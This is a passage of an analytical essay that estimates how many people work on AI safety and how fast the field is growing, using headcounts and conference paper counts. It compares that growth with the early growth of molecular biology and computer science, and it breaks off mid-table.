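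More headcounts are available for the UK AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. In June 2023, the department that would set it up employed one researcher on frontier AI, according to a UK government report. A ministerial answer, probably from later that year, puts the number of researchers at 14 (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*). *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) gives 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and a target of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By May 2024 the number had passed 30, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*.

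In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute said on its website that it had more than 100 technical staff. This seems inconsistent with The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which reports roughly 100 employees in total, presumably including policy and operations teams. Growth from 23 technical staff to 100 in about 28 months is nearly 90% a year. If only two thirds of 100 employees are technical, the rate is 58%.

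The institute's early growth fits the straight-line rule well. A line from one researcher in June 2023 to 100 in June 2026 passes through 23 in February 2024 and 31 in May 2024, almost exactly the reported numbers. This match depends on the website's figure for 2026. If the institute had fewer technical staff that year than the website suggests, its early growth would lie above the line. Under the constant-size rule, McAleese's model gives the institute 50 people throughout 2023.

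Both teams grew faster than any of McAleese's fitted rates for the field, but they are a favourable sample, because growing teams are more likely to publish their staff numbers than shrinking ones. The institute also started from one person, so its early percentage growth was bound to be very high. The two teams are mainly useful as evidence that organisations take years to reach their present size, which counts against the constant-size rule and its 21% growth rate.

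### A range for the doubling time

A doubling time of two to three and a half years is defensible, which means annual growth of 22 to 41%. The constant-size model gives a result close to the slow end. So does comparing 2022 with 2025 on the assumption that every organisation missing from the earlier list already had its present staff. The straight-line rule gives the fast end for 2016 to 2025. One reader remembered there being at most 30 people in 2015, and starting from 30 gives a doubling time of 2.3 years.

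Doubling times of 1.5 or 1.8 years assume that Todd's figure of 30 for 2017 is accurate and comparable with McAleese's counts, and there is little reason to think it is either. The best single estimate is probably a doubling time of 2.7 years, based on McAleese's direct counts of 277 in 2022 and 604 in 2025. The growth rate before 2022 is much less certain.

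## How much do definitions change the count?

McAleese's count of 604 technical researchers covers staff at organisations that mostly describe their work as AI safety. A wider definition raises the count for the mid-2020s to between 2,400 and 4,400. The lowest count comes from a list of organisations. The wider estimates are much less certain because they depend on a web search of four companies and on ratios from 2022 and 2023.

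### Staff of safety organisations

The narrow definition covers people who work full time on technical research to reduce existential risk, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. McAleese's list in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* is a little wider. It includes 21 people in an AI security category and 78 at the four organisations that largely train or host other researchers. Removing both groups lowers the total from 604 to 505, so the narrow definition gives about 500 to 600 people. This is probably too low, since readers' corrections for Google DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI alone would add at least 18.

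Counting all the full-time staff he lists at safety organisations adds about 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy, which brings the total to about 1,100. The Cambridge researcher estimates that a quarter of his centre's work is relevant. If the same is true of the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which also have broad remits, the total falls by only about 40.

### Safety staff at four AI companies

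Company staff who work on security, misuse and harmful content are harder to count because the companies don't publish the numbers. For her March 2026 Bloomberg column, Olson asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI for theirs, but they declined. She then turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other pages for staff doing safety-related work. According to the column, Glass.ai found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%.

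Glass.ai used a broad definition that covered work on aligning AI tools with human values, keeping them secure and preventing them from pushing users into psychosis. The 373 include people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Olson describes all of them as working full time, which is hard to believe of the bug-bounty participants.

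OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, but again gave no figures. xAI didn't reply. Anthropic said that Glass.ai's figure of 119 for the company "materially understates" how many people there work on reducing risks from advanced AI, and that safety was part of all its key teams. The objection is plausible, because a search of public profiles misses anyone who doesn't describe their job online, and Olson acknowledges that Glass.ai probably missed some relevant staff. But the companies have an interest in a high number, and nobody can check their objection while they keep their figures private.

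McAleese's 2025 figures for the same companies are much smaller. He lists 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, but doesn't list xAI. Glass.ai's number for Anthropic is three times his, and its total for the four companies is more than four times his total of 85. Hiring explains little of the gap, since at 30% growth a year, 85 people would have become about 97 in the six months between the two counts. The rest probably comes mostly from definitions. McAleese counts only full-time safety and interpretability teams, which would leave out most security engineers and people who block harmful requests.

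Adding the extra company staff to the 1,100 gives about 1,300 to 1,400 people. The range allows for 20 governance staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind whom both McAleese and Glass.ai may have counted. Staff at Meta and the Chinese AI developers would raise the total further, since Glass.ai searched only four companies.

### Academics and supporting roles

About 130 people on McAleese's 2025 list belong to university groups. Only one of these groups, a ten-person group at Peking University, is in China. Many other academics publish on robustness (whether a model behaves reliably when given unusual or hostile inputs) or jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). Most of them won't be on the list unless their group is known for AI safety.

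The three estimates that 80,000 Hours averaged for 2022 give a rough idea of how many people this leaves out. The estimate that included academic research was 313 technical researchers higher than the one based on McAleese's count and 384 higher than the one based on AI Watch. Academia would add at least 300 people if the gap is still the same size, and up to about 800 if it has grown in proportion to McAleese's count. Both figures are very uncertain, because the estimate that included academia had by far the widest interval of the three. It also covered only academic work that seemed relevant to existential risk, so a count of everyone who publishes on robustness would be higher.

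Supporting roles could add even more. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) explains the 80,000 Hours figure of 400, which covers only people who work directly on the problem. Hilton separately guessed that about 800 more worked in complementary roles, with a very wide 90% interval of 2 to 2,357. He made this estimate by using AI Watch to compare the number of researchers at each organisation with its total staff.

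If there are still 800 people in supporting roles, the total is at least 2,400. If there are still two people in supporting roles for each person working directly on the problem, McAleese's 1,100 people have about 2,200 supporting them, and the total could reach 4,400. McAleese's headcounts probably include some operations staff already, so adding supporting roles may count some people twice.

| Definition, each including the one above | People | Basis |
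|---|---|---|
| Full-time technical research on existential risk | 500–600 | McAleese's 2025 list |
| All full-time staff of safety organisations | about 1,100 | McAleese's two 2025 lists |
| Company staff in security, misuse and content safety | 1,300–1,400 | Glass.ai's search of four companies |
| Academics who publish on robustness or jailbreaks | 1,600–2,200 | gap between estimates for 2022 |
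| Supporting roles | 2,400–4,400 | Hilton's guess for 2023 |

At the top of the widest range, half of the people are in supporting roles, the group about which least is known.

### The "few thousand" of 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* has since estimated that "a few thousand" people focus their work on the most important risks from AGI. This count is broad because the risks it lists include AI systems that pursue their own goals, small groups that use AI to gain unprecedented power, easier access to bioweapons, and war between great powers. The list also includes the question of how to treat AI systems whose welfare may matter, so a philosopher who works on that would presumably count.

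80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* gives the same figure, but cautions that not all of these people focus on power-seeking AI. Neither article explains how the charity arrived at the number or how many of the people do technical work. The only argument either gives for it is the earlier objection that McAleese's 1,100 leaves out organisations that don't call their work AI safety. A few thousand is consistent with the widest definition in the table, but too imprecise to be much of a check.

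Someone who appears to be Todd told a reader of his newsletter that the number of people working on misalignment, not counting other risks, is in the "thousands rather than tens of thousands", based on his knowledge of the organisations. This seems higher than the charity's figure, even though that figure also covers several other risks. He also said that 80,000 Hours has commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster (a person with an exceptional forecasting record) but hasn't published them.

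### People who are hard to classify

McAleese left out company staff who only sometimes work on safety, and he acknowledged that they could raise a company's effective total significantly. Counting full-time equivalents (FTE) would solve part of this problem. If 200 engineers each spent a fifth of their time on safety, they would count as 40 FTE, as many as he lists for all of Anthropic.

Deciding which hours count as safety work is harder. A researcher who splits the week equally between evaluations and alignment counts as one FTE under McAleese's definition, which includes evaluation groups such as METR. The same researcher counts as half an FTE under Nguyen and Barnett's definition, which classes evaluations as indirect work.

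Short contracts also make the count depend on how people are counted. Suppose a programme takes 60 fellows for three months, twice a year. It has 120 fellows over the year, but only 30 FTE. On any given day it has either 60 fellows or none. A search of online profiles might find all 120, plus some from earlier years who never updated their pages.

Temporary transfers can distort a count even more. In early April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it returned to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

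Adding the 150 engineers to Glass.ai's 119 would mean that Anthropic's safety staff more than doubled in the spring and then shrank by the summer. If the engineers stayed for three months on average, they contributed about 38 FTE over the year, but only under a broad definition. The narrow definition excludes them because fixing reliability problems and protecting customer data aren't research on making models safe. It also excludes guarding a powerful model against theft, although that work arguably reduces catastrophic risk.

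### Is the narrow definition too narrow?

When Hilton posted his estimate, David Krueger objected to counting only people who work "directly" on existential risk. Krueger's own group, with 15 people, is one of the largest university groups on McAleese's list. He argued that such a count ignores many researchers whose work is technically indistinguishable from the work it includes. He also thought there was little consensus on which research reduces existential risk most. Concern about the risk was growing among AI researchers, and he worried that the count would make some of them feel that they didn't belong.

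Krueger seems right on the technical point. A defence against jailbreaks works equally well whatever its inventor worries about, so a count of useful research should include it.

The narrow count is a better measure of neglect, meaning how much difference one more person would make. Companies have commercial reasons to pay for defences against jailbreaks, but less reason to pay for research on problems that only future systems will have. People motivated by existential risk are probably more likely to choose those problems, so their number gives a rough idea of how much attention the problems receive, though some of these people also work on jailbreaks.

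The narrow count can also mislead when it is used to compare the neglect of AI safety with that of other problems. 80,000 Hours compares its count of a few thousand people with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, and the more than 8,000 at the World Health Organization. Those numbers include all staff, such as accountants and fundraisers, so comparing them with 600 researchers would exaggerate the neglect of AI safety. A similar disagreement arose in the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, where one reader suggested comparing the field with the number of people working on climate change, and another replied that the government's definition of "green jobs" doesn't refer to research jobs.

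### Level and slope

A definition can change the size of a field several-fold without changing its growth rate at all. Suppose the broad count is k times the narrow one. Over t years, the two annual growth rates are related by

1 + g(broad) = (1 + g(narrow)) × (k₁ / k₀)^(1/t)

where k₀ is the ratio at the start and k₁ the ratio at the end. If k stays constant, the last factor is 1 and both counts grow at the same rate. The table applies this to McAleese's narrow counts of 277 in 2022 and 604 in 2025, with invented values of k.

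| k in 2022 | k in 2025 | Broad count, 2022 | Broad count, 2025 | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 277 | 604 | 30% | 2.7 years |
| 4 | 4 | 1,108 | 2,416 | 30% | 2.7 years |
| 3 | 5 | 831 | 3,020 | 54% | 1.6 years |
| 5 | 3 | 1,385 | 1,812 | 9% | 7.7 years |

Quadrupling both counts doesn't change the growth rate, but fairly small changes in k do. For the broad count to double in less than two years, k would have to rise by about 30% between 2022 and 2025. If k fell by about 17% instead, doubling would take more than three and a half years.

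Relabelling raises k. Suppose 2,000 people work on robustness, security and misuse throughout a three-year period, and the number who call their work AI safety rises from 500 to 1,000. A count based on that label would show growth of 26% a year, the same as McAleese's rounded totals, even though nobody has started any new research. Researchers have a reason to change the label whenever doing so brings money or prestige.

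The British and American governments have also dropped "safety" from the names of their national AI bodies, which are now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anyone who searched for that word would miss both, even if every employee had kept the same job.

The ratio k changed between McAleese's own lists. In 2022 he counted 277 technical staff and 86 non-technical ones, so the whole field was 1.3 times the size of its technical part. By 2025 the ratio was 1.8. The whole field grew by 45% a year, while the technical part grew by 30%. Some of the difference is probably real, because governments set up new AI institutes in those years. But his non-technical estimate for 2022, the less careful of the two, may also have missed more people.

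There don't seem to be two comparable counts from different years for the wider definitions. The estimates for academics and supporting roles can't show whether k has changed, because they reuse ratios from 2022 and 2023. The broad field's growth rate is therefore unknown. It could easily be lower than the narrow field's if much of the academic work on robustness is older and already well staffed.

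A growth rate calculated from counts that use different definitions is worse than no growth rate. In two consecutive paragraphs, 80,000 Hours gives its 2022 estimate of 300 people, McAleese's estimate of 1,100 for 2025, and its own estimate of a few thousand. It doesn't calculate growth from these figures, but a reader who treated 300 and 1,100 as a series would get 54% a year, and one who compared 300 with 3,000 for 2026 would get 78%.

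The total headcount still matters for comparisons with other fields, because growth of 30% a year is more remarkable in a field of 3,000 people than in one of 600. A fair comparison therefore needs a similar definition of a researcher in both fields. Otherwise, it will match AI safety with the wrong stage of the other field's history.

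## Do research papers show the same growth as headcounts?

Counting papers avoids the main weakness of McAleese's figures for past years. Conferences publish a list of accepted papers each year, and a paper stays on the list after its authors leave the field or their organisation closes, so nobody has to guess how many were accepted in 2020. Paper counts are also the usual substitute for headcounts in older fields. But it is hard to decide which papers are about AI safety, and people usually do so years later, using a current idea of the field.

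The number of safety papers has grown faster than the safety workforce. Papers doubled about every 1.7 years by one 2026 count and in slightly under a year by another, while the workforce took two to three and a half years to double.

### A narrow count

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) counts the safety papers that ten conferences accepted for their main programmes from 2020 to 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), three cover language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL), and three cover the ethics and social effects of AI (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). The count leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports.

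The conferences accepted more than 69,000 papers, so DeepSeek language models sorted them by title and abstract. A screening model assigned each paper to AI safety, AI ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. It put doubtful cases in safety or ethics, which gave 3,172 safety candidates. A confirmation model then dropped every candidate in which safety was only a side issue, leaving 2,182.

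Silva and Oduro's definition covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. It excludes most research on the reliability of ordinary models, such as image classifiers.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 together | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% |
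| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The number of safety papers grew by 107% a year between 2020 and 2025, doubling every 0.95 years. Some of this growth came from conferences accepting nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. Safety's share of accepted papers doubled more slowly, every 1.4 years. The number of safety papers grew by an average of 68% a year until 2023 and 183% a year after that.

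The confirmation step is the least reliable part of the method. When Silva and Oduro repeated it with a model from Google, the two models agreed on 85% of papers. But most candidates pass, so the models would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One of the researchers reviewed 34 disagreements and sided with the original model in 29.

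Silva and Oduro argue that the screening doesn't create the trend, because the share of papers that passed it was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points above the confirmed share in every year. This supports the direction of the trend but not its speed. A gap of 1.5 points is small next to 6.4%, but three times as large as 0.5%. It implies about 140 candidates in 2020 and 1,600 in 2025, which gives a doubling time of 1.4 years. **The doubling time of under a year therefore depends on the confirmation model having been right to reject about three quarters of the candidates from 2020.**

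### A broad count

*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched titles and abstracts at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the main language-processing conferences for safety keywords. These included "harm", "threat", "risk" and "jailbreak", along with terms for narrower topics such as hate speech, fairness, misinformation and mental health. It found about 600 safety papers in 2022 (9% of the total) and over 2,000 in 2025 (12%), which is growth of about 49% a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years. Most of this growth came from the conferences getting larger, since safety's share of papers rose by only a third.

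Chalkidis and Søgaard didn't check their matches by hand, because they had too many papers and cared more about general trends than exact numbers. Keyword searches can produce many false matches. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tested their safety keywords on papers they had labelled by hand and found a false-positive rate of 41%. They then used a language model to recheck every paper their safety and ethics keywords had found, which removed nearly half.

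Chalkidis and Søgaard tried to avoid this by choosing more specific terms, but some false matches probably remain. For example, "risk" also has a technical meaning in statistics. The number of papers that use it in that sense presumably grows only about as fast as the conferences do, so including them would make safety research seem to grow more slowly than it does.

### Why the two counts disagree

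Comparing the same three years, 2022 to 2025, makes the gap wider, so the different starting years don't explain the disagreement. If the number of safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count rose every year, it was between 64 and 91 in 2022. From then until 2025, the narrow count doubled every eight or nine months.

The choice of conferences explains little either. Chalkidis and Søgaard left AAAI and the ethics conferences out of their main count and included two more language-processing conferences. Without AAAI and the ethics conferences, Silva and Oduro's collection has about 7,000 papers for 2022 and 16,500 for 2025, compared with roughly 6,700 and 18,000 in Chalkidis and Søgaard's.

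The remaining possible explanation is the difference in definitions. The broad count was seven to nine times the narrow one in 2022 but only about 1.6 times in 2025. One likely reason is that researchers moved to language models. Silva and Oduro class an attack on an image classifier as reliability research and an attack on a language model as safety research. A researcher who switched from image classifiers to language models between 2020 and 2025 would therefore enter the narrow count, but the keyword "adversarial attack" could put papers on either topic in the broad count.

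The topics of the papers in the narrow count fit this explanation. The numbers below are the yearly totals multiplied by the shares that Silva and Oduro report.

| Topic | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting and understanding models | 19 | about 420 |
| Attacking, defending or constraining models | 6 | about 770 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of how ideal agents reason and act) | 6 | about 8 |

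Agent foundations, which made up a sixth of the papers in 2020, has hardly grown. Most of the increase came from research on attacking, defending or constraining models, and could partly reflect a shift from studying image classifiers to studying language models.

Silva and Oduro's definition may also make growth look too fast. Its list of safety topics comes from research agendas published in 2025, so the models may have missed safety papers from 2020 that had different aims or used different terms.

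These classifications overlap little. Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety. The screening model classified only 27% of them as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics. Roytburg and Miller include robustness research, and some of the papers they labelled as safety use the word in another sense, as in reinforcement learning that avoids risky actions.

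Neither rate is clearly right. A doubling time of 1 to 1.4 years seems defensible for narrowly defined safety papers, and the 1.7 years for the broad count may be a little too long.

### Why papers can outgrow people

The table compares both counts of papers with McAleese's counts of technical staff over the same three years.

| Measure | 2022 | 2025 | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
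| Technical staff (McAleese) | 277 | 604 | 30% | 2.7 years |
| Papers, broad definition (Chalkidis and Søgaard) | about 600 | over 2,000 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Papers, narrow definition (Silva and Oduro) | 64–91 | 1,282 | 142–172% | 0.7–0.8 years |

In 2022 there was one narrow safety paper for every three or four researchers on McAleese's list. By 2025 there were two papers per researcher. The same people can't plausibly have become more than six times as productive in three years, especially as most papers have several authors, so many of the new papers must come from people who aren't on the list.

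Some of these people are probably machine-learning researchers who write an occasional safety paper. Suppose a field has 300 full-time researchers who each account for half a paper a year, and 100 occasional authors who each account for a quarter of a paper, for a total of 175 papers a year. Three years later there are 600 full-time researchers and 2,000 occasional authors, who produce 800 papers a year at the same individual rates. The full-time workforce has doubled in three years, while annual paper output has doubled every 1.4 years. The average per author has fallen from 0.44 to 0.31 papers a year.

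Publishing habits may have changed too. Much early alignment research appeared as forum posts or on organisations' own websites, and an earlier attempt to compile this literature found that subfields differed in how they communicated. If a team that used to post its results online starts submitting them to conferences, the number of conference papers rises even if the team hires nobody. Relabelling existing research as safety also raises the count of safety papers without any hiring.

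Conference papers also miss many of the people McAleese counts. Silva and Oduro found only 28 papers in six years on control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, and biological risks combined, or 1.3% of the total. McAleese lists 31 people at METR alone, where the main work is evaluations. Because the two groups overlap so little, they could easily grow at different rates.

### Counting authors

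Roytburg and Miller counted authors as well as papers. They covered twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025, except NeurIPS and ICML in 2025, whose proceedings weren't out yet. They found 9,634 authors whose papers matched only safety keywords, 16 times McAleese's count of technical staff.

Only 1,233 of those authors had written two or more of the papers, so 87% appeared just once. Some had probably only just started, while others may have been students or visitors from another field. The number of regular safety authors is probably higher than 1,233, because a single ethics keyword in any paper moved its authors to a mixed category, and people who wrote more papers were more likely to be moved. Adding the 2,328 mixed authors with at least two papers gives about 3,600, which is probably too high because many of the mixed authors work mainly on ethics.

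These totals are cumulative over six years, so we can't calculate a growth rate from them. A yearly count of safety authors would help, but we haven't found one. Silva and Oduro plan to release the labelled papers, which should make a yearly count fairly easy to produce.

There is evidence for computer science as a whole. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) divides each paper equally among its authors, so that

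number of papers = number of authors × average papers per author

Nearly all the growth in papers came from more authors, and the average number of papers per author hardly changed. Authors who published in both of the years compared did write more, but newcomers wrote less and lowered the average again. Higher output per person, including any from AI writing tools, is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the growth of AI safety papers, unless the field is very different from the rest of computer science.

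If AI safety follows the same pattern, the number of authors has grown almost as fast as the number of papers, and much faster than the number of full-time staff. Author counts can grow faster than staff counts because someone who spends one month of the year on a safety paper counts as one author but only a twelfth of a full-time employee.

### Safety's share of company publications

An informal analysis from January 2026 used Google's Gemini to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts since 2016, 86 Anthropic posts since 2021 and 233 Google DeepMind papers since 2023. Safety's share of Anthropic's posts fell clearly over time. It rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind, though the samples were small and the margins of error wide.

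Readers found problems that affect all three results. Anthropic posts much of its safety research on a separate alignment site, which the analysis missed, so its measured safety share is too low and the decline may not be real. DeepMind's papers include a lot of work in other sciences, which lowers safety's share there. All three companies also don't publish most of their research on making models more capable, so their published papers are a poor guide to what their staff do.

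Even an accurate share wouldn't show how many safety researchers a company has. If a company publishes 10 safety posts out of 20 one year and 20 out of 60 the next, safety's share falls from half to a third even though the number of safety posts doubles.

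## How fast did molecular biology and early computer science grow?

Neither field has a full census for its first decades. For computer science, the number of doctorates US universities awarded each year is a good substitute. That number doubled every 1.9 years between 1965 and 1975, hardly grew over the next ten years, and then doubled every 5.4 years until 1995. Molecular biology doesn't seem to have a comparable series, so any single doubling time for its early decades would be mostly guesswork.

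### Molecular biology

Molecular biology's starting date is uncertain, and the choice of date has a large effect on the growth rate. *When does Information become Knowledge?* (Wyatt, 1972) describes the generally accepted start as 1944, when Avery, MacLeod and McCarty published evidence that genes consist of DNA. The field became established in 1953, when Watson and Crick proposed the double helix. But Warren Weaver, who directed the Rockefeller Foundation's grants for natural science, was already using the name by 1938. A hypothetical field that started with ten people and had 1,000 by 1965 would have grown by 19% a year if it began in 1938, 25% if it began in 1944, or 47% if it began in 1953.

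The phage group seems the most promising to count. It was a small circle around the physicist Max Delbrück that studied bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. According to the National Academies' *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, its members wanted to know how one virus particle could infect a cell and about 200 come out half an hour later, and they hoped to learn what a gene is. *The development of a scientific specialty*, by the sociologist Nicholas Mullins (1972), traced the origins of molecular biology to this group.

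Mullins later developed a general account of how scientific communities form. As described in Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, a successful cluster of researchers outgrows the institution where it formed and disperses as its students make their own careers. Such a group is therefore fairly easy to count only while it is small. Once it disperses, anyone counting its members has to decide whether to include a former student who now works on animal cells in another city. According to the glossary, most groups fail, so a field that people still discuss decades later probably grew more than a typical new specialty.

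The phage group also ran a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island. Blue Skies Bench Space, a history of cancer research, credits the course with spreading the group's methods so widely that nearly all American molecular biologists can trace their training back to Delbrück, Salvador Luria or Alfred Hershey. This is evidence of the group's influence but little evidence of its size, because a biochemist with one teacher from the group counts as a descendant even if all their other teachers came from elsewhere. Attendance figures would count the people who took the course in a given period, not how many belonged to the group at one time, and would mix future members with people who only wanted to learn a technique.

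Rockefeller grants are also hard to turn into a headcount. Weaver's programme paid for physical and chemical methods in biology, and a large grant might buy one expensive instrument or support several young researchers. Many recipients presumably thought of themselves as chemists or physiologists. So the programme's spending could double without the number of molecular biologists changing.

A wider definition would include everyone who used molecular methods. Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, quotes a group of British experts who in 1968 described a broad field of research that explains living cells in chemical and physical terms. They said that only part of this field had become known as molecular biology. The broader field includes much of biochemistry, which already had many researchers when Delbrück began working on phage.

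The wider count is therefore larger at every date, but it probably grew more slowly. Suppose the phage group had 30 members in 1945, while 300 people worked in the broad field, and the broad field reached 5,000 by 1970. It then grew by 12% a year and doubled every 6.2 years. Someone who compared the 30 with the 5,000 would get 23% a year and a doubling time of 3.4 years, but much of that growth would come from changing the definition between the two dates. (All of these numbers are invented.)

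Counting molecular biologists by the tools they used would set another boundary for the field. In *Phosphorus-32 in the Phage Group*, Creager (2009) follows the radioisotopes that became essential to biologists after the war, and notes that histories of tools give a different view of the field from histories of ideas and institutions. Phosphorus-32 was useful across the life sciences as well as to the phage group, so its users would be a much larger group. Doctorate counts are less useful for molecular biology than for computing, because a student could do molecular biology for a degree in biochemistry, genetics or microbiology.

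### Computing before the first doctorates

Computing has better records, although the earliest ones include computing professionals as well as researchers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American computing society, started in September 1947 with 52 paying members. Four years later it had 1,113, according to Communications of the ACM. Membership grew 115% a year, doubling every 11 months.

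This is a poor measure of how fast computer science grew, because most of the early growth probably came from people who already worked with computing machines and now had a society to join. History of Information's *The Eastern Association for Computing Machinery* puts attendance at the society's first meeting at 78, but a symposium at Harvard in January of the same year had drawn 300. Growth from those 300 to 1,113 members was about 32% a year, with a doubling time of 2.5 years, though this still compares attendance at a meeting with membership of a society.

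ACM now has more than 100,000 members. Its membership has grown by an average of about 6.5% a year since 1951, but that average doesn't show when growth was fastest. Most members presumably aren't researchers.

The number of university departments is a closer measure of research. Purdue University opened the first computer science department in the United States in October 1962. By the end of 1965, twelve schools had a department or programme, according to London's *Who Earned First Computer Science Ph.D.?* Denning's *Eating Our Seed Corn* (1981) reports that 60 US departments granted doctorates in 1975 and 77 in 1980. By the academic year 1989–90 there were 117.

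| Period | Departments at the start | Departments at the end | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–1975 | 12 | 60 | 17% | 4.3 years |
| 1975–1980 | 60 | 77 | 5% | 14 years |
| 1980–1989 | 77 | 117 | 5% | 15 years |

The first row probably understates growth, because some of London's twelve schools awarded no computer science doctorate until 1968 or 1969. A strict count of departments granting doctorates in 1965 would be lower.

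A count of departments also misses growth inside them. According to Purdue University's *Milestones and Principal Events from 1962-1996*, its computer science department grew from ten regular faculty in 1968 to twenty in 1972, or 19% a year. In the late 1970s, by contrast, the number of departments across the country rose by 28% in five years while the number of faculty barely changed.

### Doctorates, decade by decade

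The longest consistent series, from the US government's education statistics office (NCES, 2022), covers computer and information sciences from 1964–65 onwards. American universities awarded six doctorates in the field that year and 887 thirty years later. The table shows growth in the number awarded each year and in the running total.

| Academic years | Doctorates a year | Annual growth | Doubling time | Running total at the end | Annual growth of the total |
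|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964–65 to 1974–75 | 6 → 213 | 43% | 1.9 years | 1,172 | – |
| 1974–75 to 1984–85 | 213 → 248 | 1.5% | 46 years | 3,568 | 12% |
| 1984–85 to 1994–95 | 248 → 887 | 14% | 5.4 years | 9,842 | 11% |

The growth rate for the first decade depends heavily on the starting figure. If the series began one year later, with 19 doctorates, growth over the next ten years would be 29% a year, with a doubling time of 2.7 years.

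The count also starts low partly because of how London defined a computer science doctorate. He included a degree only if "computer science" appeared in the name of its field or of the department or programme that awarded it. The first two to qualify went to Mary Kenneth Keller at Wisconsin and Irving Tang at Washington University in St. Louis, both in June 1965. The rule excludes John Holland, who graduated from Michigan's communication sciences programme in 1959, and London himself, whose 1964 doctorate came through the mathematics department at what is now Carnegie Mellon. When a university opened a computer science department, students who would previously have earned mathematics or engineering degrees began to appear in the count. Research on computing therefore grew more slowly in the 1960s than the number of doctorates did, though nobody knows by how much.

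The last column of the table is a rough guide to the number of trained researchers. The number of new doctorates grew nine times as fast in the third decade as in the second. But the running total grew at almost the same rate in both decades, because it was three times larger at the start of the third than at the start of the second.

Growth in the running total slowed within the second decade. It was 35% in 1972–73, when the total passed 600 (about the size of the technical AI safety workforce in 2025), and had fallen to 7.5% by 1984–85.

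The running total differs from the number of working researchers because it includes graduates who left research or the country. It also leaves out everyone with a doctorate in another subject, including nearly all of the field's senior people in the 1960s. The Computing Research Association (CRA, 2005) reports that non-US citizens earned about half of computer science doctorates at the time. Of the foreign students who received US doctorates in mathematics and computer science in 1999, 75% were still in the country two years later. American figures also omit people who trained and worked elsewhere, so they can't give a world total.

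### How real was the stall?

NCES figures show that the number of doctorates more than doubled between 1969–70 and 1975–76, from 107 to 244. It then fell by a fifth in two years, recovered, and stayed between 236 and 262 until 1984–85. The stall, which people often date to the 1970s, was therefore a period of about nine years without lasting growth, from the middle of that decade to the middle of the next.

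Other official figures agree less well on the later years. The National Academies' *Computing the Future* compares four series for the 1980s, from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NCES, the Survey of Earned Doctorates and the Taulbee Survey, an annual survey of computer science departments.

| Series | 1981 | 1985 | 1989 | Annual growth, 1981–85 | Annual growth, 1985–89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
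| NSF | 232 | 310 | 612 | 7.5% | 19% |
| NCES | 252 | 248 | 538 | −0.4% | 21% |
| Survey of Earned Doctorates | 248 | 264 | 531 | 1.6% | 19% |
| Taulbee Survey | 230 | 326 | 625 | 9.1% | 18% |

The series count different degrees. NSF and NCES include information science, while the Taulbee Survey excludes it but includes Canada. The Survey of Earned Doctorates includes computing theory, which other statisticians often put under mathematics. NCES has also revised its figures, and now gives 551 degrees for 1988–89 instead of 538.

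The Taulbee Survey's fast growth in the early 1980s may be partly an artefact of a change in source. Its figure grew by less than 4% a year until 1984, then jumped by 27% in 1985, when the National Academies switch to a different published source. The growth in the NSF series is harder to explain this way, since it rose by 30%, from 220 in 1982 to 286 in 1983, without an obvious change of source.

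So the stall in the late 1970s looks real, but NCES may have missed some growth in the early 1980s. Student demand grew much faster than any of the four series, with bachelor's degrees in computing rising by 27% a year between 1980–81 and 1984–85.

Computer scientists were hard to count at the time. In *Computer Manpower* (1982), Kent Curtis of NSF complained that every available source needed a great deal of interpretation. NSF had only recently begun to count computer scientists separately from mathematicians. It still classified departments with compound names by the first part of the name, so its figures for computer science departments excluded the departments of electrical engineering and computer science at MIT and Berkeley. The Taulbee Survey missed computer engineering departments and computer science groups inside mathematics departments or business schools.

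### Rising demand and the "seed corn" warnings

The contrast with undergraduate degrees is the clearest evidence that a lack of interest didn't cause the stall. Between 1975–76 and 1984–85, the NCES figures changed as follows:

| Degree | 1975–76 | 1984–85 | Annual growth |
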